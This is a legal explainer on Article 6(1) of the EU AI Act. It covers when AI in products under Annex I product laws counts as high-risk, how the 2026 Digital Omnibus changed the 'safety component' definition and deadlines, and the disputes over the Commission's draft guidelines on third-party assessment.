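# Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act: when AI in regulated products is high-risk

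## What Article 6(1) says and how it reached its present text

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, imposes lighter transparency duties on some others and leaves most AI alone. A provider's duties therefore depend mostly on whether its system is high-risk. (The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.) Article 6 sets out the test for whether a system is high-risk.

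An AI system can be classed as high-risk by two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. *AI Act*, an overview page from the European Commission, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first route and software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of the second.

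The exemption in Article 6(3) is available only for systems on the Annex III list. A provider can argue that such a system poses no significant risk because it does not materially influence decisions. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, gives document classification as one example. Because the exemption is a derogation from paragraph 2, it does not cover a manufacturer whose AI falls under paragraph 1. That manufacturer has to show that one of the two conditions of Article 6(1) is not met, and cannot rely on an argument that its particular system is harmless.

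In plain words, the conditions are these:

- The provider means the AI system to serve as a safety component in a product that one of the Annex I laws covers, or the AI system is itself such a product.
- That product must undergo third-party conformity assessment under the Annex I law before it goes on sale or into service. In other words, an independent body has to check it.

Both conditions must hold. Under the opening words of Article 6(1), they apply whether or not the AI system reaches the market separately from the product. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces this wording from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A supplier that sells a safety component to a lift manufacturer is therefore in the same position as a lift manufacturer that builds its own.

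This wording has not changed since 2024, but related provisions changed in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, or the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote the definition of "safety component" and inserted three paragraphs, 6(1a) to 6(1c), that affect how both conditions work. It also moved one law within Annex I and postponed the date on which the test starts to apply.

### The product law underneath

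Article 6(1) is hard to understand without the system it borrows from, which the EU has used for several decades to regulate many industrial and consumer goods. A directive or regulation sets essential requirements in general terms, such as that a lift must not start when it is overloaded. European standards bodies then write the technical detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The manufacturer next carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the law. It may do this alone for many products, but for others it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the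 CE marking, and the product can circulate throughout the EU.

In recitals 47 to 51 of the AI Act, EU lawmakers explain why they built on this pattern. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the articles that guide interpretation but cannot override the articles.) Product law exists to keep unsafe goods off the market, and a product's digital components, including AI, can make it unsafe. Recital 47 gives the examples of robots that must work safely in complex surroundings and diagnostic systems that must be reliable and accurate. Recital 50 ties high-risk status to third-party assessment. Lawmakers had already decided, sector by sector, which products are dangerous enough to need an outside check, and the AI Act reuses those decisions.

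The class of high-risk AI can therefore grow or shrink without an amendment to the AI Act. If a sector's law stops requiring a notified body for some product, AI in that product leaves the Article 6(1) class. As recital 51 acknowledges, an AI system can also be high-risk under the AI Act when the product containing it is not high-risk under its own law. This happens mainly with medical devices, because medium-risk devices also need third-party assessment.

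The case for adding a second set of requirements to existing product laws is that those laws were not written with machine learning in mind. Recital 37 of the Omnibus lists the risks that the AI Act is supposed to cover: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. It describes the two sets of requirements as complementary. Manufacturers who have to satisfy both have complained of overlap, and much of the 2026 reform responds to those complaints.

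### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them matters as much as the test. Since 27 July 2026, the list has read as follows:

| Section | Products | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | Toys | Directive 2009/48/EC |
| A | Recreational craft and personal watercraft | Directive 2013/53/EU |
| A | Lifts | Directive 2014/33/EU |
| A | Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Directive 2014/34/EU |
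| A | Radio equipment | Directive 2014/53/EU |
| A | Pressure equipment | Directive 2014/68/EU |
| A | Cableway installations | Regulation (EU) 2016/424 |
| A | Personal protective equipment | Regulation (EU) 2016/425 |
| A | Appliances burning gaseous fuels | Regulation (EU) 2016/426 |
| A | Medical devices | Regulation (EU) 2017/745 |
| A | In vitro diagnostic medical devices | Regulation (EU) 2017/746 |
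| B | Civil aviation security | Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 |
| B | Two- and three-wheel vehicles, quadricycles | Regulation (EU) No 168/2013 |
| B | Agricultural and forestry vehicles | Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 |
| B | Marine equipment | Directive 2014/90/EU |
| B | Rail systems | Directive (EU) 2016/797 |
| B | Motor vehicles and trailers | Regulation (EU) 2018/858 |
| B | General safety of motor vehicles | Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 |
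| B | Civil aviation, as regards unmanned aircraft | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 |
| B | Machinery (in Section A until July 2026) | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 |

For a Section A product, Chapter III of the AI Act applies directly. The AI system must meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its provider must also run a quality management system and meet the chapter's other duties. Article 43(3) makes the check on these requirements part of the conformity assessment that the product's own law already prescribes, so there is no separate AI inspection.

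The Omnibus added Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit specific AI Act duties where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The acts may limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but may not lower the overall level of protection. The amount of relief depends on these acts, which either the Parliament or the Council can block.

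Almost none of this applies to a Section B product. Under the 2026 wording of Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 apply. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Articles 102 to 109 are the important ones here because they amend the older Section B laws to require the Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in those sectors.

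So when an AI system in a car is high-risk, the Commission must consider the AI Act's requirements for that system when it next writes vehicle rules. High-risk status does not by itself make the carmaker subject to those requirements. A duty to "take into account" the requirements is looser than a duty to "apply" them, and Articles 102 to 109 set no deadline for it. In recital 49, lawmakers justified this arrangement by pointing to the technical differences between sectors and their wish not to disrupt existing approval systems and authorities.

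### From the 2024 text to the 2026 text

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates. Article 6(1) and the duties that depend on it were due to apply from 2 August 2027, a year after the duties for Annex III systems. By then, providers would need harmonised standards to know how to comply and Commission guidelines to know whether they had to.

Both were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, describes the delay to the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. They published one standard, on quality management systems, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

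The official reasons for the Omnibus included the delay in standards and the slow setting-up of national authorities. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. (Its table gives 2 August 2026 as the original deadline for both groups of systems, which is wrong for Annex I.) The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. These dates come from a footnote in the Omnibus and are safer to rely on than the 29 May date in the Parliament's briefing. The Official Journal published the text on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

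| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules apply to Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules apply to Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 102 to 110 apply | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Cut-off for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | The date on which Chapter III applies |
| Systems for public authorities must comply | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

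Some systems fall under both Annex I and Annex III. For these systems, Article 43(3) now points to the conformity assessment procedure of the Section A product law. Article 113, which sets the application dates, has no special rule for them. On a plain reading, the earlier date applies because they are also high-risk under Article 6(2).

The fourth row shows the cut-off for the grace period in Article 111(2). A high-risk system that was on the market before the cut-off is exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly. In the 2024 version, the cut-off fell a year before the rules for Annex I systems were to begin, so a system launched in that year would not have been exempt when they began. The new version sets the cut-off at the date on which Chapter III applies. Since that chapter now has different dates for different systems, the natural reading for Annex I systems is 2 August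 2028.

Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, the grace period applies to a type and model rather than to each unit, so only the first unit has to be on the market before August 2028. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a gas boiler with high-risk AI in June 2028, it can still sell identical boilers in 2035 without new certification. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Other systems have no end date, which gives manufacturers a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design unchanged afterwards.

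The meaning of "significant change" is less clear. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act equates it in substance with "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment. Systems from before the cut-off never had such an assessment under the AI Act, so the definition is hard to apply to the very systems the grace period covers. Disputes will probably centre on regular software updates.

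### The Commission's guidelines

Article 6(5) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission first consulted the public from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The guidelines were legally due by 2 February 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the senior Commission official Renate Nikolay signalled a delay a week before that date. The Commission missed the deadline.

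On 19 May 2026 the Commission released draft guidelines and opened a second consultation, as Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation was originally due to close on 23 June, but it was extended to 23 July, the day before the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert gives the original date. The later one appears on the Commission's own page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

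That timing left the draft partly out of date. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the new application dates, but its passage on the grace period still uses the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. Readers need to check each passage against the amended Act, which prevails where the two differ.

There is no sign of a final version of the guidelines as of early December 2026. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised one by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, covers that month's meetings of the AI Act's governance bodies and mentions no adoption. The Omnibus exempted Article 6(5) from the postponement, so the Commission's duty to issue the guidelines applies now, not from 2028.

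The European Commission's draft states that even the final guidelines will not be binding, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines will still carry weight in practice. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, are expected to follow them. A provider can depart from the guidelines, but it should expect to defend its reasoning to an authority that started from the Commission's. A judgment that settles the matter is probably years away, because the duties that would give rise to a dispute over Article 6(1) do not begin until August 2028.

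## What counts as a safety component

An AI system meets the first condition of Article 6(1) if it is itself a product that an Annex I law regulates, or if it is a safety component of such a product. The definition of "safety component" therefore matters only when the system is a component. When the system is itself the product, the only remaining question is whether it needs third-party assessment.

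In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI system as a product in its own right when its provider places it on the market independently, it has its own intended purpose, and an Annex I law regulates it directly. The Machinery Regulation, for example, expressly covers certain software. Such a system may still be embedded in another product. A component is part of a regulated product, or is meant to become part of one, and it remains a component even if the supplier also sells it separately. The assessment of the whole product then covers the component's safety.

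The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) reported in its July 2026 *Statement* on the draft that medical technology firms often struggle to tell whether functions such as signal filtering or physiological pattern recognition are products, components or supporting features. The distinction has mattered more since July 2026 because the new exclusion for convenience features in Article 6(1a) only prevents a system from being a "safety component". A system that is itself a regulated product can still be high-risk.

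In its reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the software industry association BSA asked for confirmation that a safety system sold on its own is not high-risk unless it is itself a regulated product. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the opening words of Article 6(1), under which separate sale makes no difference. It also conflicts with the Commission's draft, under which even a software update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk if it meets the conditions.

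### One definition for every sector

Some of the product laws in Annex I define "safety component" themselves. The European Commission considers these definitions irrelevant to classification under Article 6(1). In its view, the definition in Article 3(14) of the AI Act is autonomous and applies uniformly across all sectors. A manufacturer therefore has to apply the AI Act's definition separately, and may find that a part is a safety component under its sector's law but not under the AI Act, or the reverse.

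Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The provider has less control over whether the second test is met, because it depends on what happens when the system goes wrong, while the first depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

The Commission's examples make sense if "intended to be used as a safety component" in Article 6(1) refers to the system's intended role in the product. A provider intends its software to control a boiler's burner, for example, and the definition determines whether that role makes the software a safety component. Otherwise, it may seem odd to apply the phrase to an efficiency tool whose failure happens to be dangerous. Article 6(1b) now supports this reading, since it makes a dangerous failure sufficient whatever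 the provider intended.

### The function limb

A component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property. The provider decides that purpose, but an authority can find evidence of it in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. A system does not have a safety function just because it operates inside a product that safety law regulates.

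The European Commission gives an indicative list of preventive functions:

- detecting situations that may lead to physical harm or damage, such as abnormal behaviour in a machine
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglecting it could cause physical harm
- preventing harm directly, for example by blocking a start-up after detecting abnormal behaviour
- supervising another system that performs a safety function.

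Mitigating functions limit harm or its consequences, for example by adjusting how the product operates, triggering a safe stop or controlling another safety system. The draft's examples include a gas monitor that orders a shutdown in an explosive atmosphere, software that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures, and a train system that monitors speed limits to prevent collisions. Safety functions do not include optimising performance, improving comfort, checking bills or controlling the quality of non-safety features.

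Industry bodies dispute two items on the preventive list. On maintenance, the DIHK argued that many predictive tools serve mainly to improve efficiency, reliability and planning, and that the draft does not make clear when such a tool has a safety function. The draft offers a partial test, which is whether skipping the maintenance could hurt someone. But the same sensor data may show both that a bearing is about to cause costly downtime and that it is about to break apart next to a worker. Whether a tool like this counts as a safety component depends largely on how the provider describes it.

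BSA wanted the Commission to delete the supervision example. It argued that supervisory systems are hard to distinguish from quality control and that their failure does not lead directly to danger. The second argument is relevant to the failure limb, but the example belongs to the function limb, which depends on the system's purpose. A system that checks whether an emergency stop still works has a fairly obvious safety purpose. BSA has a better point about general monitoring software, which may track a safety system along with many other things.

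BSA also asked the Commission to accept a statement in the contract or product documentation that customers should not rely on a system for safety. Such a statement is evidence of the intended purpose, but it will not help the provider much if the sales brochure promises fewer accidents. According to the DIHK's summary of the general part of the draft, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, without consistently restricting its use, may find that its intended purpose includes high-risk uses.

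A clear restriction also helps the supplier under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026. A customer that turns a system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose becomes the provider. The original supplier must then normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

### The failure limb

The failure limb covers systems that have no safety purpose but control or influence something dangerous. The European Commission reads "failure or malfunctioning" broadly to include wrong outputs (false positives and false negatives), loss of function, drifting performance, late responses, and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. The cause may be internal, such as a programming error, or external, such as input data in an unexpected format.

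The Commission reads "endangerment" as an increase in hazard. A malfunction may increase hazard by putting a product into an unsafe state, keeping it there, blocking a protective response or allowing a hazardous operation. The relevant harms to health include illness, injury, impairment of a body function, chronic disease, and psychological trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary activities. Harm to property means loss or damage. Reputational harm, purely financial loss, minor service degradation and inconvenience without a safety hazard do not count.

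The draft is less clear about how likely the danger must be, and it gives no probability threshold. The Commission states that a theoretical possibility is not enough and that the failure must lead to endangerment "in the product context". Elsewhere in the draft, the test is only whether a failure "could" endanger someone. The draft also refers to the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On that basis, a rare failure that could kill should count for more than a common one that could cause a bruise, but the draft does not explain how to weigh probability against severity.

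Both industry bodies thought this reading too broad, especially for cybersecurity tools. The DIHK wanted a distinction between ordinary performance limits and safety-critical malfunctions, because false positives and false negatives are a normal part of threat detection. BSA asked the Commission to exclude standard products such as endpoint protection and identity management. The Commission had included cybersecurity components whose failure could endanger people or property. It noted that recital 55's exclusion for components used solely for cybersecurity applies only to critical infrastructure.

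The DIHK's proposed distinction would not work if it depended on how ordinary an error is. A missed detection is an ordinary error for a vision system, but it can be fatal if the system misses a pedestrian. The consequence of the error is what matters, and the draft already accounts for it through its concept of endangerment. The industry's concern is more convincing for tools several steps away from any hazard, where the draft gives little guidance on how long a causal chain may be.

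BSA suggested a stricter test requiring a direct link to danger, which would exclude any system that cannot act on the equipment it analyses and whose outputs a human reviews. Article 3(14) contains no such exclusion. Human review may well make a dangerous outcome less likely, which is relevant to whether a failure endangers anyone. But it cannot be decisive in every case, because a person who reviews a list of alarms will not notice an alarm that the software failed to raise.

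Article 3(14) also supports BSA's view that a risk to fundamental rights is not enough to make something a safety component. The definition mentions only health, safety and property, so a component that treats some users unfairly, without endangering anyone or anything, does not meet it. The Commission could be read as suggesting otherwise when it writes that the concept leaves out public interests "beyond health, safety and fundamental rights".

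### A gas boiler, step by step

The European Commission illustrates the difference between the two limbs with AI in household gas appliances. Suppose a manufacturer puts two AI systems into a boiler. One adjusts combustion to burn less gas, and the other learns when the family is home and schedules the heating accordingly.

1. The boiler is an appliance burning gaseous fuels, so an Annex I law covers it. Both AI systems are components of it and not products in their own right.
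2. The purpose of the combustion optimiser is energy efficiency. This is not a safety function, so the optimiser does not meet the function limb.
3. The next step is to consider its failure. If the boiler's design means that a fault in the optimiser could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the optimiser meets the failure limb and is a safety component.
4. The heating scheduler also has no safety purpose. If it fails, the house is cold or the bill is higher. It meets neither limb and is not a safety component.

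Whether the optimiser is high-risk then depends on the second condition, third-party assessment of the boiler. The scheduler is already out.

The draft applies the same reasoning to other products:

- **Lift doors:** A system that controls door timing and detects obstacles may serve only to run the lift efficiently, but it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure a passenger.
- **Lane assistance:** A carmaker may intend the system to make driving more pleasant, but unexpected steering could cause a collision, so it is a safety component too.
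- **Music in a toy:** A system that recommends songs in a connected toy has no safety function and cannot hurt anyone by failing, so it is not a safety component.

The Commission classifies lane assistance as a safety component even though a driver is normally there to correct the steering, so the example also bears on BSA's argument about human review.

Small differences in function or setting can change whether a system counts as a safety component. In agriculture, the Commission treats a system that decides where to spray chemicals as a possible safety component, because it might not account for people nearby. A system that forecasts yields is normally not one. Most smart home devices, including the typical thermostat, also fall outside the definition, but a smart door lock or a child lock may fall within it, depending on its design and foreseeable use, particularly by children and vulnerable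 people.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Commission's draft quotes the 2024 wording of Article 3(14). European Union lawmakers rewrote that definition because, according to recital 7 of the Omnibus, it was not clear enough for providers and could make more systems high-risk than the actual risks justified.

| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "safety function" | No definition | An intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of persons or property (Article 3(14)) |
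| Failure that endangers persons or property | Makes a component a safety component | Same wording in Article 3(14) |
| Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control | No specific rule | Not safety components (Article 6(1a)) |
| Systems whose failure would endanger health and safety | No separate rule beyond Article 3(14) | Safety components, notwithstanding Article 6(1a) (Article 6(1b)) |

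The draft guidelines are less outdated on this point than the old quotation suggests. The Commission published the draft after the negotiators had reached their deal, and according to the consultation form reproduced in BSA's reply, the draft takes the changes to the definition into account. The Commission's non-binding explanation of "safety function" is almost identical to the wording that is now law in Article 3(14).

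Article 6(1a) usually does not change the result. A system that serves only convenience was never a safety component under Article 3(14) if its failure is harmless, and it still counts as one under Article 6(1b) if its failure would endanger people. The word "solely" narrows the exclusion further, so it does not cover a maintenance tool that its provider sells both to cut costs and to prevent accidents. Under recital 7, the safety function has to be "an intended purpose" of the system, but it does not have to be the only one.

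It is less clear whether actual use or the provider's intended use counts. Article 6(1a) refers to systems "solely used" for the listed aims, whereas recital 7 refers to what the provider intends them to do. If customers start relying on a convenience feature for safety, the two provisions could lead to different classifications. The recital's reading fits better with the rest of the definition, since a provider has to classify its system before anyone has used it. But a recital cannot override an article, and no court has yet decided the point.

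#### Damage to property

Article 6(1a) may matter where a failure threatens only property. Article 3(14) covers "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". For example, an AI system might optimise the efficiency of pressure equipment in a sealed area that nobody can enter during operation. A failure could destroy the equipment without hurting anyone. Under Article 3(14) alone, the optimiser is a safety component. On a literal reading, Article 6(1a) now excludes it, and Article 6(1b) does not reverse the exclusion.

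Two arguments weigh against that result. First, a function whose failure could destroy equipment is hardly a "non-safety related" aspect, so Article 6(1a) would not apply. Second, lawmakers described the target in recital 7 as systems that could harm "the health and safety of persons or property".

The drafting history does not settle the matter. In the compromise text of 13 May 2026, printed in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the recital defined a safety function only in terms of risks to persons. The final recital added property. Lawmakers may have wanted property protected throughout and overlooked Article 6(1b), or they may have considered property and deliberately left it out there. The first explanation seems stronger, but a manufacturer whose product poses a risk only to property cannot be sure which interpretation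 will prevail. Few products will raise the problem, because most fires and explosions that threaten property also threaten people.

#### Backup safeguards

A more common problem arises when a product has an independent safeguard. Suppose the boiler from the earlier example also has a conventional sensor that shuts off the gas when combustion becomes dangerous. If the AI optimiser fails, the sensor stops the boiler before anyone is hurt. Neither the amended Act nor the draft states whether the optimiser is still a safety component.

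The case for excluding a component backed by a shut-off starts from the European Commission's own example, in which an optimiser qualifies as a safety component only if the product's design allows its failure to cause harm. The Commission also names system architecture and the effects of failures as key evidence of whether a component's failure endangers health and safety, and both include the shut-off. Article 6(1b) also refers to failures that "would" endanger health and safety, which is arguably a stricter test than "could".

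A component may still count as a safety component even if a backup would catch its failure. The Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and a boiler relying on its last safeguard, which could also fail, is more hazardous than one working normally. If any backup were enough to rule out classification, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a weak one.

The DIHK asked the Commission to settle this by taking redundancy, fallback mechanisms, human oversight and independent safety layers into account. Its comments were about critical infrastructure, but they addressed the same failure criterion. The most defensible position is probably that an optimiser falls outside the failure limb if a safeguard independent of the AI reliably brings the product to a safe state. The manufacturer would need a documented failure analysis to show this. The argument does not work for AI with its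 own safety purpose, because the function limb covers it however many backups the product has.

### Whether the definition is now too narrow

Trade unions feared that the Omnibus would take too many systems out of the high-risk class. In a letter of 6 May, industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, warned the Parliament's lead negotiator that a narrower definition risked "de facto deregulation" of AI that affects workers' safety (*Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus*, 2026). After the deal, the federation complained that negotiators had weakened the definition. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) similarly feared that AI in products used by workers could reach the market without high-risk classification (*AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, 2026, republished by its Estonian member, EAKL).

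BEUC, the European consumer organisation, focused on how the reform would change the Act's scope, not on the definition of a safety component. Its press release *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) criticised the Parliament's plan to remove whole product groups, such as toys, smartwatches and medical devices, from the Act's direct scope.

The unions' most concrete example is a forklift truck whose AI detects an imminent collision and applies the emergency brake. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the ETUC in August 2026, Ståhl and Romani describe a scenario in which the system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake instead. They warn that any further narrowing of the definition of a safety component could take AI-supported braking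 out of the high-risk category.

The definition now in force does not have that effect, because the system's purpose is to prevent collisions, which is a safety function under the new wording of Article 3(14). Marketing the system as "driver assistance" would not bring it under Article 6(1a), because preventing collisions is not a non-safety aspect of assistance. Article 6(1b) would also apply, because a brake that does not engage, or engages suddenly under a heavy load, can injure someone. Even the DIHK, which wanted a narrower high-risk class overall, asked the Commission to name collision-avoidance systems in machinery as potentially high-risk.

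Ståhl and Romani warn about a future change, so the current text does not refute them. But much of what goes wrong in their scenario has a different legal cause. The forklift gives no warning that explains the failure and keeps no record that would help investigate it. Chapter III of the AI Act addresses such problems with its transparency and logging rules. Forklifts are machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B, so those rules no longer apply directly to a forklift even if its braking system is high-risk.

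## When a product is required to undergo third-party assessment

The second condition of Article 6(1) is that the product must be "required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment" under its Annex I law. Lifts clearly meet this condition, because no manufacturer can sell one without involving a notified body. Most of the dispute over this condition concerns products like toys, whose manufacturers can avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards.

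### Modules A to H

The EU's product laws choose their checks from a common menu. Decision No 768/2008/EC sets out eight main procedures, called modules A to H, with several variants, and each product law then specifies which modules a manufacturer may use. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission sorts them by the stage at which a notified body takes part:

| Module | Design | Production |
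|---|---|---|
| A (internal control) | Manufacturer alone | Manufacturer alone |
| A1, A2 | Manufacturer alone | Notified body or accredited in-house body |
| B, followed by C | Notified body | Manufacturer alone |
| B, followed by C1, C2, D, E or F | Notified body | Notified body |
| D1, E1, F1, G, H, H1 | Notified body | Notified body |

Module B is an examination of the design, and a second module must always follow it to cover production. An accredited in-house body is a testing unit inside the manufacturer's organisation. The Commission does not discuss whether a check that such a unit is allowed to carry out counts as "third-party" for Article 6(1).

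Lawmakers are supposed to match the module to the product. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, reserves module A for products that have a simple design and production process and pose a low risk to the public. The AI Act can therefore use the choice of module as a measure of danger, but only a rough one, because the Blue Guide also tells lawmakers to consider how complex the design is and whether the product is made in large or small series.

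### Where different products fall

| What the product's law allows | Examples | Second condition met, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| No route without a notified body | Lifts, household gas boilers, respirators | Yes |
| Module A, but only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements | Toys | Yes |
| Module A with no such proviso | Gardening gloves; radio equipment, as regards safety | No |

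This table completes the example of the gas boiler with two AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2016/426 requires a notified body to assess every gas appliance, so the boiler meets the second condition. If a fault in the combustion optimiser could produce carbon monoxide, the optimiser is high-risk.

The same law can require third-party assessment for some products and not others. Under the regulation on personal protective equipment, a maker of gardening gloves can do the assessment itself under module A, while a maker of respirators needs a notified body. The classes of medical devices and the lists in the Machinery Regulation divide products similarly.

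The Commission does not say outright that products in the bottom row fall outside Article 6(1), but this follows from its reasoning. In its view, the decisive factor is whether the law subjects the product to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale. That scrutiny can be a third-party assessment or an "equivalent" mechanism, and the Commission counts module A as equivalent when the manufacturer may use it only by applying harmonised standards. Manufacturers of products in the bottom row may use module A without that condition, so the law requires neither form of scrutiny.

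### The dispute over optional module A

The wording of Article 6(1) is the best argument against the Commission. A toymaker that applies the right standards can bring a toy to market without contacting a notified body, so it is odd to describe that toy as "required to undergo" third-party assessment. Article 6(1) does not mention equivalent mechanisms. The standards are not really mandatory either, since the toymaker may go to a notified body instead. In 2026, lawmakers added three paragraphs directly after this wording but did not change it.

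Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm commentary, reports that many businesses had relied on the literal reading and assumed their AI was not high-risk if their product went through module A alone. It describes the draft as a challenge to that position. Another law firm, William Fry, presents the same passage as confirming what the law already meant, and calls it the draft's most operationally significant clarification. The two firms agree on what the Commission means but differ on whether it is departing from the accepted view of the law.

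The Commission relies mainly on recital 15 of the new Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509. Under this recital, toys with AI safety components that require third-party assessment are high-risk. If the manufacturer can opt out of that assessment by applying harmonised standards, its choice of procedure "should not affect the classification". This addresses the disputed question directly, and it comes from the same Parliament and Council that amend the AI Act. But it is only a recital in a different law, which does not apply to toys until August 2030. Until then, toys are covered by the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, which has the same standards-based option but no such recital.

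The amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act is stronger evidence because it is binding, although the Commission does not cite it in this part of the draft. Where product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may use that option only if it has also applied standards covering the AI Act's requirements. If the option alone kept a product's AI out of the high-risk class, this rule would apply to almost nothing.

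Even on the literal reading, the rule could still govern a toymaker's choice of procedure if the AI system in the toy is high-risk because its use appears in Annex III. But the literal reading does not explain a sentence that the Omnibus added to Article 43(3), which says that high-risk classification "in accordance with Article 6(1)" does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, including any option to rely on harmonised standards. Lawmakers evidently expected some products to be high-risk under Article 6(1) and still have that option.

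If the literal reading depends on which procedure each manufacturer chooses, two companies could sell identical toys with identical AI, and only the one that went to a notified body would have a high-risk system. The other would avoid both outside scrutiny and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission rejects this result, arguing that being able to choose a procedure does not let the manufacturer decide the risk classification.

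The Commission's conclusion is therefore probably right, though Article 43(3) supports it better than the idea of "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" does. On this view, a product is "required to undergo" third-party assessment if the law governing it requires one by default, even if the manufacturer can avoid it by applying standards. A court could read the wording differently, but a manufacturer that relies on module A to avoid high-risk classification takes a considerable legal risk.

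### Classification does not decide the procedure

A high-risk classification does not automatically require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Recital 20 of the Omnibus states that Article 6(1) "should not be understood" to have that effect. If the product's own law offers a route based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still use it when the product contains high-risk AI.

But the route now has an extra condition. Suppose a company makes a toy robot whose AI stops the motor when a child's finger comes too close. Preventing injury is the purpose of the AI, so it is a safety component, and on the Commission's reading it is high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company can use module A only if it satisfies both of these conditions:

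- It has applied harmonised toy standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements for the toy.
- It has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. (Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt where suitable standards are missing.)

A company whose standards cover only some of the requirements, such as accuracy and robustness but not data quality, needs a notified body. A company that qualifies for module A avoids an outside check before sale, but it still has to meet the requirements, from risk management to human oversight.

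The law firm Steptoe says the 2026 change means that a provider does not need third-party assessment solely because its product contains high-risk AI. That matches the last sentence of the relevant subparagraph of Article 43(3), but it leaves out the condition about AI standards in the first sentence. The two sentences are hard to reconcile, because if the toy standards are complete and the AI standards are not, the toymaker has to go to a notified body because the robot contains high-risk AI.

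It is safer to assume that the condition still applies to the toymaker. The last sentence could be read as releasing the toymaker from it, but that reading would leave the first sentence with no effect, and recital 20 refers to relying on harmonised standards to comply with both the product law and the AI Act.

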